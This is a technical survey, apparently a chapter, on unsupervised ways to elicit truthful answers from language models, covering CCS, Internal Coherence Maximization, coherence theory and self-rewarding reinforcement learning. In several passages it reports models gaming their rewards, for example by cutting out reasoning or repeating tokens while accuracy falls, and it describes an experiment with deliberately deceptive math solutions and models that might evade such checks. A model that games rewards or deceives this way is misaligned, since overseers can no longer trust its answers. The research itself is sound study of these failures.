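Here p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻ is its probability that the "No" text is true. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get zero loss by answering 50% to everything. The second term raises that probe's loss to 0.25 per question. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

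Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. The researchers chose whichever interpretation gave an accuracy above 50%, which requires knowing a few correct answers. On ten varied datasets, CCS with this step did better than asking the model directly.

### Other patterns with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of its loss is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that perfectly detects mentions of animals therefore has the lowest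 possible loss, as does one that perfectly detects truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing each of a probe's two probabilities p for a question with 1 − p flips its answer but does not change the loss, in a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. This can be done for any choice of questions, so for every probe and every possible set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

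These theorems show that rival probes exist, but not that training would produce them, or even that a simple probe could express them. The researchers therefore ran experiments. In several, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

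In a more realistic version, the researchers again chose an opinion at random and presented it in the prompt as the view of a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Her opinions are as consistent as the truth, since she doesn't think a review is both positive and negative. In another experiment, the prompt explained Alice's general position without giving her verdict on each text. On articles about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict what she would think. A probe like this is much like the human simulator from the argument about latent knowledge.

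Some of these prompts strongly emphasized Alice's opinion. One described her as an expert whose answers everyone copied, so a model trained to continue text would benefit from representing her opinion prominently. A model already fine-tuned to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The experiments show that CCS can find the wrong pattern, but not how often it would do so on ordinary data.

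Farquhar and colleagues also cast doubt on whether consistency explains CCS's successes. They tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and has no consistency term. PCA made predictions much like those of CCS. Both methods seem to find whatever differs most between the "Yes" and "No" texts, which is often truth on clean data.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) first tries to remove the distracting pattern. It sorts the pairs of texts into clusters with similar activations and subtracts each cluster's own average. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this removes the difference between them. The method helps only if the distracting pattern produces clusters, and even then the next most prominent pattern may not be truth.

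### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, rather than reading the model's activations, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

Suppose the model has labelled a set of examples D. To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one:

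P(D) = sum of log p(label | its example, all other labelled examples)

This is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can recognize. Labelling everything "true" also follows a simple rule, so ICM counts contradictions as well. The developers supply general constraints, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right, or that A can't be better than B if B is better than A. With I(D) as the number of contradictions, the score is

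U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts. The researchers started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical connection to labelled ones are much more likely to be picked.
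3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try all the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest U(D).
5. Keep the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has fallen by some amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T).

T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. A change that lowers U(D) by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step but only about 21% at the thousandth. This lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on and makes it more selective later. The search took two to four steps per example on average.

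### A worked example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4. That leaves four consistent ways to label them. The table compares three of these with labelling all four statements true. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and α is 50.

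| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −102.2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −321.9 |
| All four | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

Labelling 1 and 4 true does badly because no familiar idea of harmlessness favours both lying and correct code. Labelling 1 and 3 true follows a clear rule, but that rule reverses what the model has learned about the word "harmless", so the labels are less probable. ICM avoids the ambiguity in CCS in this way because its labels are the words "true" and "false", whose meanings the model has already learned.

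The last row has the highest score even though it contains two contradictions (the formula counts each one twice, once in each order), because with α = 50 the penalty is too small to matter. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) alone left many contradictions, so the search also resolves them directly. When the researchers removed the consistency requirement from a task on chatbot preferences, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label, but on a task about common misconceptions the results were only moderately worse.

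### Results on tasks with known answers

The researchers tested ICM on Llama models that had only been pretrained. The 8-billion-parameter model judged solutions to grade-school math problems in GSM8K-verification, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the other three tasks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model accepts popular misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it judged which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers chose this task because models are much better at it than people.

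| Task | CCS | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Author gender | not reported | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

On three of the tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on the correct answers. On Alpaca it did better than the dataset's labels, but each of those labels came from one person, while the test used the majority verdict of four. On the blog posts, five people hired for the study were right about 60% of the time, and their labels helped little as training data.

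A model may tolerate some wrong labels, so Wen and colleagues also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These gave clearly worse results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's remaining errors reflect mistakes in that understanding, and training on them would reinforce those mistakes.

The team also designed a task that ICM should fail. They pretended to like poems about the sun and built pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". After training on ICM's labels, the model did no better than chance when asked which poem was better. Labeling every sun poem as better would have been perfectly consistent, but the idea of a good poem has no particular connection to the sun. ICM would also fail on any value that developers hold and the model doesn't already associate with their description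 of the task.

### An assistant trained without human labels

The most ambitious test used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Hundreds of real chatbot conversations don't fit into one prompt, so the researchers changed how they measured predictability. They split the comparisons into groups, fine-tuned the model on the labels of all but one group, used it to relabel the held-out group, and repeated this for the other groups.

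Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on the finished labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good.

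The scores came from the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so the result shows that the two assistants were about equally good by that reward model's standards. People also chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" and had to trust that the model interpreted them as intended, which the paper says people still need to check.

The human labels also seem to have become harder to beat as the models improved. An earlier version of the paper, which Anthropic published on its alignment site, used the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. A separate test of the reward models found the same pattern. With 5,000 examples, ICM was slightly better than human labels for Haiku but worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. The trend is discouraging for a method aimed at superhuman models, though it covers only two models.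 Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to beat human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

ICM's elaborate search may contribute little to its results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried much simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). Fabien Roger worked on both studies.

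Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was alone enough to close between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model the kind of question and the form the answer should take. Much of the apparent gain from elicitation therefore comes from showing a pretrained model what the task is.

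Their best method used two parts of ICM. It put the model's own predictions into the next prompt as examples, a technique called bootstrapping, and corrected any contradictions after each round. This closed 83–100% of the gap when prompting and 91–99% when fine-tuning, without calculating mutual predictability. It also took much less compute than ICM, which has to recheck every existing label each time it considers a new one and so took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples.

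The researchers also struggled to reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with Wen's team that their settings were right, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

They found a more basic flaw in the TruthfulQA test. ICM's constraints for that dataset came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if the key gave them the same label. Suppose four answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and the key marks all four false. A model that is sure the Rome answer is false then gets the other three right automatically. TruthfulQA would otherwise be the most relevant of the four tasks, because it tests whether coherence favours the truth over what many people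 believe. Because of this leak, the score of 90.9% is weak evidence on that question.

The simple methods also stopped improving as the data grew. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and in some runs their accuracy fell to 50–55%. The researchers argue that a model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while elicitation can only bring out what it already knows.

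### Why coherence might track truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. This equals the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. ICM's measure is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

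In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. It gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the remaining 70% equally between four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so each gets 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, with a score of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, against −2.51 for each of the others. A model that answered the questions separately would choose mustard for burgers, because its total chance there is 35%, compared with 30% for mayonnaise.

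The most coherent set of answers is the one most likely to be entirely correct, but it can contain fewer correct answers on average. In the example, if the model's probabilities are right, mustard and ketchup are each correct 35% of the time, while mayonnaise is correct only 30% of the time.

The theory treats coherence as regularization, which means favouring simple explanations so that a model doesn't merely memorize its training data. A set of answers with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to write down, so coherent answers have short descriptions. Suppose someone has checked N of the answers, chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

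√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where L is the length of the description in bits. With 1,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 32 points for a 100-bit description and 15 points for a 20-bit one.

The length of a description depends on which model assigns the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem shows that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when those probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that produced the correct answers. They conclude that developers should use a pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest available sample of that distribution.

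The theory's biggest assumption is that a pretrained model's probabilities approximate the correct answers. Pretraining teaches a model what people write, so this holds only where people usually write the truth. If most texts repeat the same mistake about a drug, the model will assign the mistake a high probability, and the mistake will be easy to reconcile with everything else the model has read. The paper argues that a false but coherent set of beliefs would usually contradict something in the pretraining data, and that better reasoning would expose more of these contradictions. It acknowledges that nobody has shown this is enough to single out the truth.

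The "optimality" theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. It concerns only the worst case, so a different method could do better on typical questions. It applies to a mixture of checked answers and coherence, while ICM uses coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining takes the place of the checked answers, but present this as a conjecture.

In one of their small experiments, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately deceptive ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it was given them one at a time. But giving it related solutions together raised the probability of the honest ones more than that of the deceptive ones. Deceptive solutions may be harder to make consistent with one another because each has to avoid facts that would expose it. The researchers warn that this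 may not hold for deception that arises naturally or for models trained to evade such a test.

In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 school mathematics problems and repeatedly revised each answer in light of the others. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. It would have reached 46% if the researchers had used an answer key to stop each run at its best round. In preliminary runs with a simpler procedure, the answers sometimes lost their variety, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the procedure had settled on answers that were coherent but often wrong. Similar problems arise when developers use agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning.

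### When another pattern stands out more than the truth

The datasets in the ICM study were all unusually convenient, with roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, an answer to every question, and no other pattern more noticeable than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* removed these conveniences one at a time. It tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several related methods on Llama models. In place of ICM, it used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

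The researchers first added distractions to school mathematics problems. The model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to each problem, and the researchers attached the distraction to one of the two at random. When the distraction was a statement that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. Accuracy seems to fall further when the distraction is more salient to the model, as people's opinions apparently are.

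A more natural test used political statements labeled for accuracy and for left or right leaning, where the two labels were unrelated to each other. Every method mostly sorted the statements by leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all still did so when it asked about accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. On a set of online comments, when the prompt asked for sexually explicit ones, most methods detected toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

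These results support Farquhar and colleagues' prediction that later methods would have the same weakness as CCS. They are also more worrying than the banana experiment, because nobody had to insert a strange word. Political leaning is a real and consistent property of the statements, and the methods found it instead of the truth even when the prompt named what to look for. However, the study tested only probes and prompts, and the models answered without reasoning first. Fine-tuning or reasoning might help a model judge the property it was asked about.

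### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Developers who look for rare failures can't expect balanced data. For example, most of the commands that an AI agent runs on a computer are harmless. The researchers trained their methods on sets of command sequences in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then tested whether the methods scored safe sequences higher than malicious ones. Guessing would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one half the time. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method ranked them correctly more than 75% of the time.

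A probe trained on an easy, unrelated task, judging which of two numbers is larger, did better. It never used the unbalanced data, so the imbalance couldn't harm it. It scored 87% on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% on the 8-billion-parameter model. If the model is capable enough, a little reliable supervision on an easy task can therefore work better than a lot of unlabelled data on the real task.

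In mathematics, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training data was correct. This was expected, because every "true" text is then right and every "false" text is wrong, so subtracting each group's average also removes the information about truth. By the same reasoning, both methods should have failed when every solution was incorrect, but they did at least as well as with balanced data. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it.

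Finally, they mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. Mathematics would account for 50% of the variation in scores if both varied equally, and it accounted for no more than 60% with any unsupervised method. Some of these methods scored the mathematics accurately, so they could find answers that the model knew. But they gave nearly as extreme scores to the political claims, so extreme scores are a poor guide to which labels are safe to use for training.

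## Rewarding a model for agreement and confidence

The coherence searches in the last section chose labels before training on them. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, recomputing the reward from fresh answers at every step. This requires no labels, but the reward depends on the model being trained, so training can raise it by making the answers more accurate or just by making them more alike.

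### Majority votes and confidence scores

The best-known reward of this kind comes from *TTRL* (2025), by Zuo and colleagues. The name is short for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that researchers use to test it, without seeing the answers. The model writes N answers to each question, often 64, and each answer receives

r = 1 if its final result is the most common one among the N answers, otherwise 0

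The method needs results that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it can't be applied directly to essays.

Confidence rewards don't need a vote. They measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. For an answer of T tokens, the main versions are:

- Self-certainty: the average over the T positions of −log V − (1/V) × Σ log p(v), where V is the size of the model's vocabulary and the sum runs over every token v in it. This measures how far the probabilities are from being equal.
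- Token-level entropy: the average of Σ p(v) log p(v), which is entropy with a minus sign. It is highest when the model is certain of each token.
- Trajectory-level entropy: the average of log p(token), counting only the tokens that the model actually wrote.
- Probability: the product of those same probabilities.

If a model had only two tokens to choose from, a 50/50 split would have a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. A 90/10 split would have a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy of 0.33.

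These rewards often work well at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report that Zuo and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, with both scores based on the majority vote of 64 answers. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its original majority vote.

*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the same hard mathematics problems. It trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B-Base and a Llama model already trained to reason on examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

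| Reward | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.5% | 37.7% |
| True answers | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 40.2% | 22.1% |
| Token-level entropy | 37.2% | 22.4% |
| Self-certainty | 36.6% | 38.0% |

On both models, the majority vote produced about three quarters as much improvement as true answers did. All the confidence rewards helped Qwen, but the two entropy rewards made Llama much worse than it was before training.

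### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. Most of its answers are wrong, but the right one is the most common, so it will win a vote over enough samples. Training the model to give the winning answer could then raise its accuracy on this question from 40% to nearly 100%.

If the model instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer. Taking more samples makes this more likely, and training towards the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to nearly 0. The model started with the same accuracy on both questions, but here its errors were concentrated on a single answer rather than scattered. Random and systematic errors among human labellers differ in much the same way.

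If 70% of the questions are of the first kind and 30% are of the second, training would raise overall accuracy from 40% to 70%. Voting would already have scored 70% before training, so training would only teach the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have chosen by voting.

The vote also discards information that might help tell the two kinds of question apart. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting reduces dozens of answers to a single label. It treats an answer with a 40% share the same as one with a 97% share, although the first is probably much less reliable.

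### How training sharpens a preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does to a model's answers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Yuxin Zuo, the first author of the original method, was the project lead. With the usual penalty, β × D, for moving away from the starting model, the best possible model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, as in the earlier example of a judge with blind spots. If the most common answer has a share p, its new share is

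p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the answer's odds by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts with a 60% share rises to 80%, because its odds go from 1.5 to about 4.1. If each later round starts from the newly trained model, the share reaches 92% after the second round and 97% after the third. He et al. call this process sharpening because training makes the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

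Their theorem says that the most common answer's share converges to 100%, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of about e^(−1/β) per round. The model ends up giving only that answer, though it can still reach it through different lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as before. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The most common answer stays the same throughout training, which is likely if the model gives enough answers per vote.
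2. Each update raises that answer's share.

In practice, each round is one small update that doesn't reach its optimum, so the share grows more slowly than in the example. The second assumption also looks too weak for the conclusion, since a share could keep rising without ever passing 90%. The stated rate is better read as describing rounds that do reach their optimum.

The result also depends on measuring D from the latest model in each round. If D were always measured from the original model, the share in the example would stay at 80%. But with β = 0.1, the share would be above 99.99% even then.

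The theorem considers one question at a time. He et al. extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also reinforce the answer the model already favours. For a single question, the outcome therefore depends on whether the answer the model initially favours is correct.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a whole data set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as a reward based on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which researchers call collapse.

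The team tested whether better settings would prevent this by varying the randomness of the sampling, the size of each update batch, the strength of the penalty on D, and the number of answers per question. They did this for the majority vote and the four confidence rewards described above. Some settings helped a lot, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. When the team combined everything that had made training more stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

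The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority vote and self-certainty declined slowly and didn't collapse during the first pass through the data. The probability reward made answers extremely short. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so the model can raise it greatly by dropping the reasoning. If the model is 90% sure of every token, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35%, while a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.003%.

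The two entropy rewards produced repetition instead. They average over tokens, so length alone doesn't change the reward, but a model can raise the average by adding tokens to which it assigns high probability. If it follows 100 tokens at 90% probability with 100 repeated tokens at 99.9%, the average log-probability rises from −0.105 to −0.053 while its answer stays the same. Similarly, in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a model rewarded for agreement ended up answering 0 to different questions.

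He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The consistent results across five rewards support this conclusion, but they tuned extensively on only one small model. Other models varied widely in how long they lasted. A Llama base model with 8 billion parameters failed by step 40 and a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size fine-tuned on reasoning remained stable throughout the run.

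The researchers also suggest using the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more, and measuring the collapse took less than a fifth as much computation as that training. The test requires an answer key, although the researchers say it doesn't, because they define the collapse step as the point where the model's rewards match the true rewards less than 1% of the time.

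### Single problems and small data sets

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding confidence, to see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes. On 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

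Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Each time, the model became able to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These were the two problems that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were especially promising choices. Even so, the sharpening theorem can't explain the result, because it treats every question in isolation.

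Stability also depended heavily on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs with the majority-vote reward, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems, but the model consistently collapsed with 512 or more. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random starting points. They suspect that a model can memorize its preferred answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

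He et al. then picked 32 problems on which almost all the majority votes were wrong. The model converged fully on those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate competition tests still improved. They conclude that agreement rewards are safe for test-time training, where the data set is small.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on the tests themselves. Overall, the models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably before training. During training, they learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse on 21.6%.

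The damage was greatest for the weakest model. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned to solve 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8%. The Llama model's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because it became more reliable on problems it could already often solve. Once a wrong answer had become the most common one in a vote, the right answer rarely replaced it.

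The two studies measure different kinds of safety. Using a small data set may protect a model's general ability, but it doesn't protect the model's answers to the questions in that set. Protecting those answers matters more in test-time training, because its purpose is to improve them.

### Why many problems collapse together

Sharpening explains why a model becomes certain of a wrong answer to a particular question, but not why it would give the same answer to every question, or why this would happen only with a large data set. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces both effects to the parameters that questions share.

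The theory starts with N questions that each have two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where z is the logarithm of the odds of answering +. The number uᵢ belongs to that question alone, while v is shared by all of them. In a language model, v could be a general tendency to answer "yes" or to use a particular format, and λ is how strongly it affects each question. When the model gives three answers per vote, the average pull towards the answer it already prefers is

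F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is that answer's probability. The pull is zero at 50%, strongest at 79%, and weaker again above that.

Suppose half of the questions lean towards + and half towards −, all with 62% confidence, so their pulls on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly towards +, confidence rises on the questions that lean towards +, which strengthens their pull, and falls on the others, which weakens theirs. The pulls no longer cancel, and v moves further towards +. Above 79% confidence the effect reverses, because higher confidence then weakens a question's pull, and the imbalance shrinks.

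Collapse therefore depends on a race between each question becoming confident in its own answer and the shared preference growing large enough to override those answers. A question's own parameter changes only when that question comes up, which happens less often in a larger data set, but the shared parameter changes at every step. More questions mean that the model stays uncertain for longer, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

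N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F_max/F_start))

Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance at the start, F_start is the pull at the model's initial confidence, and F_max is the strongest possible pull, about 0.096.

Ding's simulations gave a critical number of about 536 questions when λ was 0.1 and initial confidence was 62%. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Starting at 54% confidence lowered the critical number to 189, and starting at 75% raised it to 8,740. Doubling λ cuts it to roughly a quarter. It is a coincidence that 536 is close to the range where He and colleagues' model began to collapse, because Ding chose λ for the simulation and nobody has measured it in a language model.

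Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network often collapsed, and more often with more training questions. A second version subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels any preference that applies equally to all inputs. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added such a preference back in. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause collapse in this network, because Ding changed them directly.

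The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. The best predictions based on the initial network were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. In one set-up, initial confidence was so high that the theory predicted almost no risk of collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the way questions influence each other changes during training. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models and calls doing so the most important next step.

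### How wrong votes can still help

Shared parameters can also explain why training on wrong votes sometimes improves a model. Wilson and colleagues argue for looking at the whole batch, because each update combines the effects of many questions. In their experiments, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. Wrong labels matter when many of them push the model in the same direction.

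Suppose 100 questions each push the model one unit in a useful direction, and wrong labels on 30 of them each add another one-unit push. If these extra pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about √30 ≈ 5.5 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 30. In a batch 100 times as large, the useful push would total 10,000 units and unrelated errors only about 55, but errors in a shared direction would total 3,000, still 30% of the useful push.

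The researchers compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on five Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After correcting for random differences between batches, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

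They also deliberately corrupted the true rewards, either by flipping them at random or by applying the same rule to every question, which flipped the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Random flips weakened the update without changing its direction, because flipping a share ε of the rewards multiplies the average update by (1 − 2ε). With the shared rule, a 30% error rate was enough to push the model slightly away from what the true answers would have taught it. Self-certainty, which favours confident answers to every question, had a cosine of 0.90. The earlier distinction between random and systematic errors therefore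 also holds for self-generated rewards, but here an error counts as systematic if it moves the shared parameters the same way on many questions.

This helps explain how a trained model can outperform its original majority vote. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's vote was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

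Training on true answers still did better, raising the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote rewards. The errors also added up over successive steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Twenty steps is short compared with the hundreds that collapse usually took in He and colleagues' experiments, and Wilson and colleagues don't analyse later training.

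Their results and Ding's could both be right. Errors that are mostly unrelated at first could gradually become correlated as one shared preference grows. Measuring the errors throughout a run that ends in collapse would test this, but neither study did so. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) states that the field still lacks a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable.

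Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions and when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. Lin and colleagues' findings are consistent with the second concern, since their models trained repeatedly on a fixed test set and learned to solve very few new problems. But He and colleagues found that repeating a small set of questions was the best way to avoid collapse. Developers may therefore have to choose between fresh questions, which let errors cancel, and repeated ones, which limit how far the model drifts.

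### Rewards from a coin toss

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the true answers, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

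Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally. Shao and colleagues attribute their net effect to clipping, which limits how much a training update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% can't go above 1.2%. A token at 90% never reaches its limit, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which favours what the model already tends to do. For Qwen's mathematics models, that includes reasoning by writing code, which helps them solve problems.

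Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

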